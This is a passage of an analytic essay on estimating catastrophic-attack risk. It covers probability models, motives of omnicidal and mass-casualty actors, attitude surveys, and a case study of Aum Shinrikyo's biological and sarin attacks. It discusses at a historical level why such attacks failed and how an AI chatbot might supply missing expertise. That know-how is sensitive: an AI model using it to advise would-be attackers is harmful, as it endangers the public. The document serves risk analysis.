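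When attacks are rare, the choice between the two filters hardly matters. If 0.12 attacks a year would occur without any filter, the chance of at least one is a little over 1 per cent a year with either. If 12 attacks a year would occur, the difference is large. The filter that judges each attacker separately would let at least one attack through in about 70 per cent of years. The filter that fails all at once would do so in only 10 per cent of years, but each of those years would have about a dozen attacks. The filter that fails all at once would be better against a pathogen so deadly that one release is enough. For weapons that each destroy one city, a dozen attacks in the same year could be much worse than a dozen spread over a decade, because there would be no time to recover or to fix the filter.

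A person's chances of success at different steps are also linked. Reviewers of an early draft pointed out to Righetti that anyone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually capable or determined, and so has a better than average chance at the later steps. He raised his estimates for those steps in response. Multiplying average people's success rates at each step therefore underestimates the overall chance of success, unless success is mostly a matter of luck.

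### People who learn in order to attack

The formula also treats E as a fixed pool of capable people, each of whom may or may not turn violent. But some attackers learn a skill because they already want to kill.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every attacker is of this kind. Training another million peaceful biology students would then raise E and lower P in proportion, leaving the number of attacks unchanged. The danger would depend on how many people in the whole population were willing to attack and how hard it was for them to learn the skill. An AI tutor makes learning easier, so it could greatly raise the danger even if the number of people with the skill barely changed, since only those with a reason to learn would do so.

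This is a problem for multiplying a P measured among today's experts by a larger E. The result will be too high if most of the newcomers acquire their skill for ordinary reasons and are more peaceful than today's experts, and too low if would-be attackers are the most eager to learn.

### Variation between people and uncertainty about everyone

Sotos says that variation in P shortens survival. This holds for differences between people when the average P stays the same. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that neither does is 25 per cent. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the chance that neither does is only 9 per cent.

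With realistic numbers the effect almost disappears. If 10,000 people each have a one in ten million chance, the probability of getting through the year is about 99.9 per cent. If one of them has a one in 1,000 chance and the rest are harmless, the probability is lower by less than one in a million. Whether the danger comes from one person or is spread across thousands makes hardly any difference to the total risk, though it matters a great deal to the police.

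Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has the opposite effect. Suppose there are a million empowered actors. If P is certainly one in a billion, the chance of surviving 700 years is about 50 per cent. Now suppose instead there is a 90 per cent chance that P is practically zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100 million. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of surviving 700 years is now about 90 per cent, because there is almost no danger in the likelier case, although civilization is almost certain to end in the other. The risk in the first year is about 0.1 per cent on either assumption, and the chances of survival differ noticeably only over longer periods.

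That comparison kept the average P the same, so it doesn't show that ignorance makes anyone safer. People who are unsure about a tiny probability usually start from a best guess and allow that it may be many times too high or too low. Suppose the best guess is one in a billion, but the true value is equally likely to be that, 100 times lower or 100 times higher. The average P is then about 34 times the best guess. This uncertainty raises the risk in the first year from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where P is highest, but leaves the chance of surviving 700 years at about 50 per cent.

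Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains a related point that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made about the Fermi paradox. The usual calculation multiplies a single best guess for each step on the way to an alien civilization, which makes an empty galaxy look very surprising. When they replaced those guesses with ranges that reflected how little anyone knows, an empty galaxy was no longer surprising. Multiplying best guesses about attackers can mislead in the same way, so any single number for the risk is suspect.

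Estimates of P vary widely. Righetti estimated in several ways how many people in a million would attempt such an attack each year. Known plots with chemical, biological and similar weapons suggested about 0.01 for people with a science or engineering degree. A comparison with other kinds of violence, including attempts to assassinate American presidents and pilots who crash on purpose, suggested about 0.1. Multiplying the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent gave figures as low as 0.00002, though he considers this an underestimate. Some answers to his survey went up to 100, but he suspects those respondents misread the question.

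Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it, which would be over thirty times the rate of known incidents. He expects uncertainty about motive to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the rest of his model, although governments with access to secret files may be able to reduce it more.

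## Wanting many deaths and wanting everyone dead

Righetti's estimates of P cover anyone who tries to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Such a person might hate one city or the whole species. People who hate the whole species are presumably much rarer, so an estimate that counted only them would be far lower. Which estimate is right depends largely on the weapon.

### Aims and motives

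*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts people who are willing to destroy the world by four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many have only one of these as their ultimate goal, but the aims can overlap. For example, someone who wants to destroy civilization may accept that billions of people would die.

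Torres treats people's motives for such an aim as largely independent of the aim itself. The main motives are apocalyptic belief, radical environmentalism, negative utilitarianism, and personal grievance or nihilism. The table sorts the cases from Torres and from Kallenborn and Ackerman by aim and motive.

| Motive | Killing much of humanity | Destroying civilization | Starting a global war | Causing extinction |
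|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic belief | Christian Identity movement | None | Aum Shinrikyo, Islamic State | None |
| Radical environmentalism | RISE, Pentti Linkola | Theodore Kaczynski | None | Gaia Liberation Front |
| Negative utilitarianism | None | None | None | Only an argument among philosophers |
| Grievance or nihilism | None | None | None | None |

Eleven of the sixteen pairings have no real example. With so few cases, some of the gaps may be due to chance, but others have likely explanations.

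Apocalyptic believers expect the present world to end and, usually, something better to follow. Such beliefs are common. In a 2010 Pew poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Nearly all of these people are content to wait. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a danger only in the activist minority who think they must bring about the end themselves, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

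Extinction is missing from this row partly because of religious doctrine. Torres (2017) points out that Christianity and Islam teach that every soul is immortal and that humanity will end up divided between heaven and hell, which rules out human extinction. This offers limited reassurance, because a believer who killed everyone might think that nobody had really been lost.

Some radical environmentalists want humans to go extinct because they think other species would be better off. But someone can want humanity to die out without wanting to kill people. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and coercion. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would end the species without killing anybody.

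Others in this row are more violent, at least in what they write. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto called humanity a "virus" and a "cancer". A notice in the *Earth First! Journal* in 1989 asked for research on a virus that would kill only humans, but it used a crude joke name for the species, so it is hard to know how serious it was. The group RISE wanted to kill almost everyone and repopulate the Earth with a small circle of enlightened revolutionaries. Its members didn't have omnicidal intent, because they meant some people to survive. Terrorism studies has few cases of omnicidal intent, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* calls the wish to wipe out humankind "by no means common among terrorists".

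In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, seems to require destroying humanity, since people who don't exist can't suffer. He called someone who would do this a "benevolent world-exploder". The doctrine gives no obvious support to the three lesser aims, because killing half of humanity would leave the other half to grieve and live with the destruction.

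Torres infers that a negative utilitarian would choose a weapon that is very likely to kill everyone over one that would leave survivors to suffer. But someone who prefers a reliable weapon may still use an unreliable one if they have nothing else, especially if they expect the future to contain enormous suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had adopted negative utilitarianism, but a man with related views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025.

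The last row is empty because people with a personal grievance have mostly attacked small targets. Torres's examples are the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who demolished buildings in his town in 2004 after a zoning dispute. Torres thinks this type probably has the most potential members, and that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button if they had extended their hatred from their schoolmates to the whole world. But that condition assumes most of what needs to be shown. Heemeyer was the only person who died in his attack, and some residents who sympathised with him said that he had tried not to hurt anyone.

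### When the death toll no longer depends on the aim

An attacker with a bomb can kill fewer people by putting it somewhere less crowded, but can't kill anyone beyond its reach. With a single bomb, therefore, someone who wants all of humanity dead is no more dangerous than someone who wants to kill a crowd.

A contagious disease can kill more people than the attacker intends. Suppose an attacker wants to kill about 1,000 people and infects 10,000 with a disease that kills one in ten. The table shows how the death toll depends on the average number of people each patient infects.

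| People each patient infects | Total cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | About 6.4 billion | About 640 million |

If each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, every round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If the average is above one, the rounds grow until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. The attacker wants the same thing in every row, but the deaths range from 1,000 to 640 million.

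The last row comes from a standard formula for the size of an epidemic. It assumes that nobody is immune at the start, people mix evenly and they don't change their behaviour. In reality, people would stay at home, and governments would impose quarantines and look for a vaccine. But even if these measures prevented 99 per cent of the deaths, 6.4 million people would die.

Anyone estimating the risk from such a weapon should therefore count everyone who would release it, however many people they intend to kill. Suppose that, among everyone with access, 1,000 people want to kill a crowd of strangers and ten want everyone dead. If nothing deterred the first group, counting only the omnicidal people would miss 99 per cent of those who would release the weapon.

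Extinction is harder to bring about. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that natural barriers and human countermeasures make it very difficult for any disease to kill everyone, although they fear that biotechnology may eventually overcome these obstacles. Killing the last survivors might require an attacker who continued after most people were dead, which someone who wanted 1,000 deaths would have no reason to do. Anyone worried about Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, should therefore count everyone who wants mass casualties, but someone worried only about extinction has reason to give extra weight to the few who want everyone dead.

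An attacker could also provoke a war that does more harm than they could do alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but might provoke states into using theirs. This would work only if leaders reacted in particular ways at an already tense moment, so the attacker couldn't rely on it. A person who wanted only to hurt one government might start such a war without meaning to.

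Even an attack that stays small could leave the world more vulnerable to a later disaster. In one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples, terrorists kill many people with an engineered pathogen, and governments respond by severely restricting biological research. When a dangerous natural pandemic arrives, scientists lack the tools to deal with it. The terrorists never wanted a global catastrophe. But the catastrophe also depends on a bad decision by governments and an unlucky sequence of events, so the example is little evidence of how dangerous any one attacker is.

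### People with a side to protect

Many of the people who could do more harm than they intend have good reason to avoid contagious weapons, which might kill their own side. This applies to some of the worst killers in history. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors count 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They consider fanatical ideology a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes, and those ten account for 68 per cent of the deaths.

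Fanatics of this kind divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". They want a weapon that kills only the second group, which an ordinary contagious disease won't reliably do. So although many people have proved willing to take part in mass murder, far fewer would release a plague. Governments and armies also carried out most of these killings, and their members had orders to follow and comrades beside them.

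Even people who are ready to die usually want their own group to survive. Torres notes that suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots sacrifice themselves for that purpose. Such a person will accept the risk of catching a disease they release, but may be put off by the thought of their family catching it.

The deterrent doesn't work on a loner who cares about nobody, and it may not work on people who expect their own side to be spared. RISE expected its chosen few to be spared, and Aum's followers believed their organisation would protect them. Apocalyptic groups may also care less than others about losing supporters. Torres quotes the terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, who argue that fear of offending a political constituency doesn't restrain these groups, because they think they are fighting the ultimate battle.

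A group can also misjudge what it will survive. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of the Islamic State, which set out in 2014 to conquer Iraq and Syria. At its peak, it probably had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion. It faced a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. People who take a gamble like that might convince themselves that they could keep a disease out of their own towns.

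In the example with 1,000 would-be mass killers and ten omnicidal people, if the deterrent stopped 90 per cent of the larger group, 100 would remain, ten times the number of omnicidal people. It would have to stop 99 per cent to make the two groups equally large. Nobody has measured how well the deterrent works, but it would have to be extremely effective before one could safely ignore everyone except the omnicidal.

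### What surveys measure

When asked how many omnicidal actors there are, Althaus once said he knew of no quantitative estimate. He was more interested in people who would make the long-term future worse if they gained power. He named Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, and he thought none of them would have wanted to destroy the world. His later work on public attitudes accordingly deals with vengefulness and cruelty.

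*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries about eternal punishment. Some respondents gave all three of these answers: that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. They made up between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

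Careless clicking doesn't easily explain these figures. "Forever" was the last of eleven options, so someone answering at random would choose it only about 9 per cent of the time and would also have to give the other two answers. But the samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable.

Even if everybody answered sincerely, wanting people in hell is nearly the opposite of wanting humanity extinct, because eternal punishment requires its victims to exist forever. The answers are more relevant to mass-casualty intent. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and the respondents said that at least that many deserve the worst suffering imaginable, though that doesn't mean they would inflict it themselves.

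*What is malevolence?* reports a survey answer that comes closer to what an attacker with a contagious weapon would need, because the person answering accepts suffering too. Of more than 37,000 people, over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant suffering with them. But "some people" could mean a former boss, and "suffer" could mean public embarrassment. About 3 per cent of people who took surveys on a website about dark personality traits gave a whole set of answers that the essay describes as worrying in somebody with great influence over advanced AI, but visitors to such a website are not a random sample of the public.

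The essay also points out that dark traits lie on a continuum, so any count of "malevolent" people depends on a fairly arbitrary cut-off. Callousness tends to go with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, which the essay describes as somewhat reassuring because they make it harder to gain and keep power. The same weaknesses would make it harder to finish a long laboratory project.

Far more people must hold the attitude than would act on it. Most of Righetti's estimates of how many able people would attempt a biological attack were 0.1 in a million per year or lower. If that is right, and 16 per cent of able people (160,000 in every million) share the attitude, fewer than one in a million of those who share it would attempt such an attack in a given year, even if all the attackers came from that group.

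### Why a hypothetical button is poor evidence

Even asking people directly whether they would end the world can give unreliable answers. In *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, an informal poll on the forum LessWrong, two of five voters said they would release something that left the Earth lifeless after untold suffering. The same share of the world's population would be an implausible 3.2 billion people. One person who voted no added that there was nothing wrong with pressing the button, so a vote didn't reliably show even what the voter thought of the act.

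YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) used a proper sample, but its question mainly measures how much people trust one another. Half of the 1,112 American adults in the sample considered a world in which everyone must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Sixty-four per cent chose blue and 19 per cent red. A person who presses red is certain to live, and if everybody pressed red, nobody would die, so it would be a mistake to read the 19 per cent as the share of Americans who would let billions die.

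Even a clear yes to a clear question would be weak evidence, because yes is easy to say. The person might be joking, angry that day, or defending a philosophical position. Linkola, a Finnish environmentalist, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button meant that millions would die, but there is no record of him trying to kill anyone. His imagined button leaves out the months of work, the chance of failure and the sight of the victims, all of which might change a person's mind.

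People's answers about death also depend on how the question is put. *Survey Results* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a survey about when oblivion would be better than suffering. Respondents who supported a right to suicide were only slightly more likely to prefer oblivion. The post concludes that people's opinions differ widely and are inconsistent across situations. Someone who prefers death to pain in one imagined case might therefore choose the opposite in another, so it would be rash to infer from one such answer that they would end everyone's suffering by force.

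Some destructive wishes are also temporary. *The desire to end the world* describes how its author hated kindergarten and dreamed that a nuclear war would destroy it. Many people have presumably had a fantasy like this without ever becoming dangerous, but someone with the means to carry it out could do so before the wish passed.

Surveys can also undercount, since someone who really planned to kill millions would have good reason to answer no. If only one person in a million had such a motive, a survey of a few thousand people would be very unlikely to include one. And if 0.1 per cent of respondents said by mistake or as a joke that they would press a button to kill everyone, they would outnumber the sincere ones by a thousand to one.

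Any count could also go out of date. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more violent environmentalists and apocalyptic movements. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a scenario in which people compete to commit the most shocking atrocities in realistic simulations, and open talk of destroying humanity becomes more normal until some people mean it. Neither source gives numbers, but both suggest that the motive could become more common.

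### Grading the residual by what people would give up

A proposal from the effective altruism community grades members of the apocalyptic residual by how much they would sacrifice, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The grades run from people who would anonymously give money to a catastrophic project but risk nothing else to people who would endure torture and the deaths of those they love. The proposal covers only people who would accept the deaths of their own group, so it leaves out anyone who would attack only foreigners or another ethnic group.

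A second scale measures how much difference a person must expect to make before they would act. Some people would act only if they were sure of causing the catastrophe, while others would make great sacrifices to raise its likelihood by a fraction of a percentage point. People also differ in whether they want extinction or would accept fewer deaths. Someone can rank high on one scale and low on another, like a rich donor who wants everyone dead but won't risk prison.

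The size of the residual depends partly on technology, because people differ in how much they would give up to cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose that ten people in a large population would give up their lives, 100 would accept years of work and a high risk of prison, and 1,000 would give up a weekend if they thought nobody would catch them. Each group includes the smaller ones. If an attack requires the attacker to die, the residual has ten members. If AI made it a weekend's work with little risk, the residual would have 1,000, although nobody's wishes had changed.

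Better odds of success would have a similar effect, and Righetti allowed for this by doubling the rate of attempts among people with less training. Making an attack harder or riskier for the attacker could shrink the residual without changing anyone's beliefs. The threat of prison would deter some people at the bottom of the scale but have little effect on those already prepared to die.

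## Aum Shinrikyo, a group with money, scientists and a wish for mass death

The leaders of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo gave up careers, savings and families for their guru, and several of them later tried to kill large numbers of strangers for him. From 1990 they repeatedly sprayed what they believed were deadly biological agents around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows nobody fell ill. In 1994 and 1995 they killed 21 people, by the official count, with the nerve gas sarin. Few groups that wanted mass death have had as much money and scientific training. People cite the case to argue both that the rarity of such intent protects the world and that it soon won't.

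The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), a report for a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. The prison limited interviews to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of the biological programme declined to talk. The second edition, published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012), drew on more interviews and withdrew the claim that the group's factory had produced some sarin. In it, the team warns that other mistakes probably remain.

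### Money and recruits

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He had about 1,300 followers by July 1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts Japanese membership at about 10,000 in 1995. EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* gives a peak membership of around 50,000, mostly in Japan and Russia.

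Aum's monks and nuns gave the group everything they owned, and their number grew from 3 at the end of 1986 to 390 three years later. New members could pay thousands of dollars to drink a little of Asahara's blood. The group spent about $7 million on an election campaign in 1990 and then built a chemical factory. The United Nations estimated that the factory and its contents cost $30 million.

Asahara lectured at universities and drew many followers from them. Hideo Murai, who later directed the weapons work, had studied astrophysics and done research for a steel company. Fumihiro Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month to become a monk. Seiichi Endo had been doing doctoral research on viruses, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Nakagawa and Tsuchiya had each had strange mental experiences and wanted an explanation for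 them.

Amodei expects education and good prospects to keep skilled people from mass murder, and he names Aum as an exception. These men had both, but they joined to meditate and became willing to kill only under Asahara's influence, so anyone who examined their characters as students would probably have found little to worry about.

### From predicting a catastrophe to causing one

In 1985 Asahara began to preach that the world was heading for ruin and that he could help prevent it. He later said this would take 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns. By 1988 he had about a hundred, and he began to teach that only Aum's community would be saved. The next year he decided to hasten Armageddon.

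Asahara first ran 25 candidates for parliament, in February 1990, and reasoned that if they lost, it would be a sign from God to go ahead with the destruction. He received 1,783 of about half a million votes, and none of the other candidates won. That spring he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

By then the leaders had killed people. When a follower drowned by accident during a religious exercise in 1988, they secretly burned the body. Early in 1989 they strangled the man's friend, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave the group. Asahara then preached that an enlightened person may kill someone to save them from hell. That November his men murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, together with his wife and their one-year-old son.

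Nakagawa took part in the Sakamoto murders and became depressed afterwards. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where a video of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Twenty years later, Danzig and colleagues asked Nakagawa whether any of the later violence had troubled him, and he replied that unfortunately it had not. They found no sign that any leader balked at moving from ropes to poisons, or from chosen victims to random ones. Bleek adds that each crime made it harder to leave, because everyone involved had something to hide.

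Only about a dozen people carried out the attacks. Around a hundred others helped build and run the chemical factory, many of them probably without knowing its purpose. Ordinary members heard that enemies were about to attack Aum with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya, who was convicted of making sarin, maintained that Murai asked him for it so that the group could learn to detect it, but he had an obvious reason to say so.

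### Did they want everyone dead?

By the definitions used so far, Aum's intent was mass-casualty rather than omnicidal, because Asahara planned for his own people to survive and wanted to rule. At the time of the 1990 releases, he urged followers to escape a coming disaster by attending a three-day seminar on Ishigaki, an island far south-west of Tokyo, and about 1,000 people came. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group aimed to take over Japan and then the world, and in 1994 it gave its leaders ministries modelled on those of a government.

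According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, by 1991 Asahara was teaching that Armageddon was inevitable and necessary to purify the world. He had also taught that killing could be a kindness to the victim. Nothing in these beliefs limited how many people outside the group could die, and that included nearly everyone in Japan. It is less clear that he wanted all of them dead, since he would have needed subjects to rule. Nakagawa told his interviewers that everything depended on Asahara's moods and that there was no logical explanation.

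Some of the group's interest in weapons had little to do with religion or power. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind the choice of weapons and compared the leaders to children who tire of one toy and pick up the next. Most of the leaders had loved science fiction since boyhood. They discussed plasma guns and giant space mirrors, and several travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for earthquake machines.

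The two deadliest attacks also had narrower aims than the end of the world. At Matsumoto in 1994, the group was trying to kill judges who were about to rule against it. It attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 because Asahara wanted to stop a police raid, according to the Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Danzig and colleagues think he also hoped for a disaster great enough to fulfil his prophecy and bring him to power.

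Aum expected to survive, which matters because contagious weapons might deter anyone who cares about their own side. Members travelled to Central Africa to look for the Ebola virus, in October 1992 according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project and in 1993 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. If so, the fear of infecting fellow believers did not stop the group from considering a contagious weapon. This is weak evidence, though, because Bleek thinks the group made a serious effort with only two biological agents, neither of which normally spreads from person to person.

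### What the attacks did

Between March and July 1990, Aum used trucks 20 to 40 times to release a liquid that its leaders hoped was deadly. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the authorities didn't notice. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

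The group gave up for a time, then tried a second agent in 1993, spraying it from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria were a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. Bleek reports that Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

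The group had more success with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya made a small amount of sarin in 1993, and the group tried twice that year to kill the leader of a rival religious movement. On the second attempt, their truck caught fire and one of the attackers nearly died. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin beside the judges' housing in Matsumoto, but the wind carried it to the neighbours and the judges survived. The police investigated one of the victims, who had weedkiller at home.

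On the morning of 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin in five carriages on three Tokyo subway lines. The table compares the figures for this attack with those for the sarin attack in Matsumoto, which come from the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Other Violent Incidents*.

| Attack | Source | Deaths | Injured | Who counts as injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | Public Security Intelligence Agency | 8 | About 140 | Victims in the trial records |
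| Matsumoto | Danzig and colleagues | 8 | 200 | Not stated |
| Matsumoto | Council on Foreign Relations | 7 | Over 100 | Not stated |
| Tokyo | Prosecutors in October 1995, cited by Danzig and colleagues | 11 | 3,796 | Mainly people who sought compensation |
| Tokyo | Later count in Danzig and colleagues | 13 | 6,252 | Mainly people who sought compensation |
| Tokyo | Public Security Intelligence Agency | 13 | Over 5,800 | People who received state benefits |

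Accounts give different death tolls mainly because some victims died long after the attacks. The eighth Matsumoto victim died in 2008, so older accounts give seven deaths. Some recent accounts give 14 for Tokyo, apparently because they add a victim who died in 2020. The official *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020) still gave 13 in its October update.

The injury figures for Tokyo include many people with mild symptoms. Danzig and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm, though some of those exposed still had problems with memory and movement more than seven years later.

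### Advice the group lacked and advice it ignored

The biological programme lacked competent people. Endo had trained with viruses, but he worked with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the report, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The group went straight to making enormous quantities of material without first establishing that it was dangerous. Afterwards, the group couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed the bacteria.

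An expert adviser could have settled that argument and might have stopped the group from wasting years on useless material. It is less certain how much more the adviser could have helped. Danzig and colleagues compare growing dangerous organisms to a sport or a foreign language, which people can learn only partly from books. Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit knowledge applies here, and the contrast with chemistry supports it, since Tsuchiya learned to make sarin mostly from published papers.

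Aum's need for secrecy kept it from recruiting an outside expert, who might have gone to the police. Its leaders instead chose from among the believers they trusted, whatever those people had studied. They also made equipment that they could have bought, partly to avoid attention, and it kept breaking down. A chatbot would partly solve the problem of finding an adviser, because a group can consult it without recruiting anyone, though the company that runs it may see the questions.

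But the group did receive some good advice, which its leaders ignored. The man converting the truck that caught fire in 1993 had warned Murai that it would, but Murai ordered him to carry on. In April 1994 Tsuchiya, the best chemist in the group, objected that the others were using an inferior method and was severely scolded. Nakagawa and another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, had breathed in some of Endo's bacteria without falling ill and suspected that the bacteria were harmless, but the attacks went ahead.

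Rank explains much of this. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, while Tsuchiya was quiet and junior. Endo kept his programme through years of failure. CNAS describes leaders who exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. A better adviser would have helped little while the person receiving the advice had reasons not to pass it on. Asahara could have used an independent adviser to check Endo's claims, but he had shown little interest in checking anything.

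Asahara's impatience caused other failures. He demanded attacks at short notice, and his deputies set production targets that nobody could meet. Murai asked for about 70 tonnes of sarin soon after Tsuchiya had made a few grams. The rush to build the factory led to leaks and accidents, and the group shut it down at the end of 1994 before it had produced any sarin. Technical help might have prevented some of the accidents, but it would not have made Asahara more patient.

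At critical moments, fear of the police did the most damage to the programme. The police were remarkably passive and Japan had no law against making poison gas, but when officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. After the press reported traces of sarin compounds near the group's site on 1 January 1995, the leaders destroyed their stock. When they learned in March that a raid was coming, they had about two days to prepare the subway attack. The sarin they used was about half as pure as at Matsumoto, and the attackers failed to open three of their eleven bags.

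Danzig and colleagues believe the subway attack would have killed many more people if the group had kept its earlier stock. No adviser could have removed the threat of a raid, but good advice might have made discovery less likely by shortening the work, since police and neighbours have more chances to notice a project that takes months than one that takes days.

A lack of advice therefore held Aum back, mostly in biology, where nobody in the group had the right experience. But obedience to Asahara caused some of its worst mistakes as well as its violence. Members murdered a family when he told them to, and they didn't stop projects that they could see were failing. A group that tolerated argument would have made better weapons, but someone in it might also have refused to use them.

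### Did the danger pass, or did the world get lucky?

Bleek thinks the case suggests that a successful biological attack is harder than people often claim. Aum had millions of dollars, a doctor and a trained virologist, but it still failed for several separate reasons, each probably enough on its own. An adviser who solved one of these problems would have left the others. Even with a dangerous strain, the group would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and few outsiders would have fallen ill.

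In the years after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts about 25 years after the attacks, when nothing on the scale most of the forecasters had in mind had happened. They had expected other groups to soon follow Aum's example, but hardly any tried as hard as Aum had.

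Steven Bucci, a former adviser on cyber security, draws the opposite conclusion in Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011). He writes that Aum had several chances at a far deadlier attack and missed them only through luck and its "strange internal dynamics". Danzig and colleagues are more careful but also alarmed. They stress that Aum kept returning to these weapons after every failure, and that its second sarin truck and later equipment were better than its earlier ones. Nakagawa believed Aum would have reached mass production within a few more years. In a passage quoted by CNAS (2011), Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty but a few hold a bullet.

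Aum's failures came mostly from how the group was run, not from bad luck. A leader whom nobody dares to contradict will make bad technical decisions again and again, and such leaders are common in groups that turn to mass murder. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to have the same problems with secrecy and hierarchy. This is the best support the case offers for the view that the rarity of omnicidal intent still protects us, because the obedience that made Aum's members willing to kill also made them less capable of it.

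Aum is weaker support for this view than it looks, because bad management did not stop its chemical weapons work. One capable chemist was enough to produce a weapon that killed people. In 1990, the leaders drove what they believed was a lethal poison into Tokyo and sprayed it dozens of times, and only their incompetence protected the city. They lost interest in particular weapons but never in mass killing, which counts against the claim by Amodei's critics that people with the motive will lose interest before they finish.

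Aum was also careless. It kept having accidents, including one in July 1994 when fumes from the factory reached the neighbours, and none persuaded the group to stop. If Aum had held a contagious pathogen, an accidental outbreak might well have come before a deliberate one. A count of would-be killers would also have left out the factory workers who didn't know what the factory was for. But everyone there was working on a project that a few people had started in order to kill, so Aum is poor evidence that malice is the wrong thing to count.

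### One group and the rate of such groups

Aum shows that a well-funded group of scientists can try to kill people at random on a large scale, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often this will happen. If Aum was the only group of its kind in the forty years from 1985, standard statistics for rare, independent events give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number of such groups in a period of that length. This is equivalent to a rate between one group in 1,600 years and one in about seven.

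Even this range does not correct for the choice of period. People study these forty years because Aum was active in them, which makes such groups look more common than they are.

The share of Aum members who took part in the attacks is also not a valid estimate for the general public. If a dozen people out of 10,000 took part, the share was about one in 800, far higher than Bostrom's one in a million. But Asahara had spent years picking out the most devoted members, isolating them from their families and involving them in crimes. The figure reflects what his methods could do to a self-selected group, and a lone chatbot user hasn't been through anything similar. It also doesn't show how many of the dozen would have attacked anyone without him.

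The count of one may be too low. The authorities learned about the 1990 releases only after the subway attack led them to investigate the whole movement. If Aum had fallen apart after its election defeat and a summer of spraying liquid that proved harmless, its attempts might never have become known. Other groups may have tried and failed without being discovered. That would make the motive more common than the record suggests, but more of the people who had it would also have failed.

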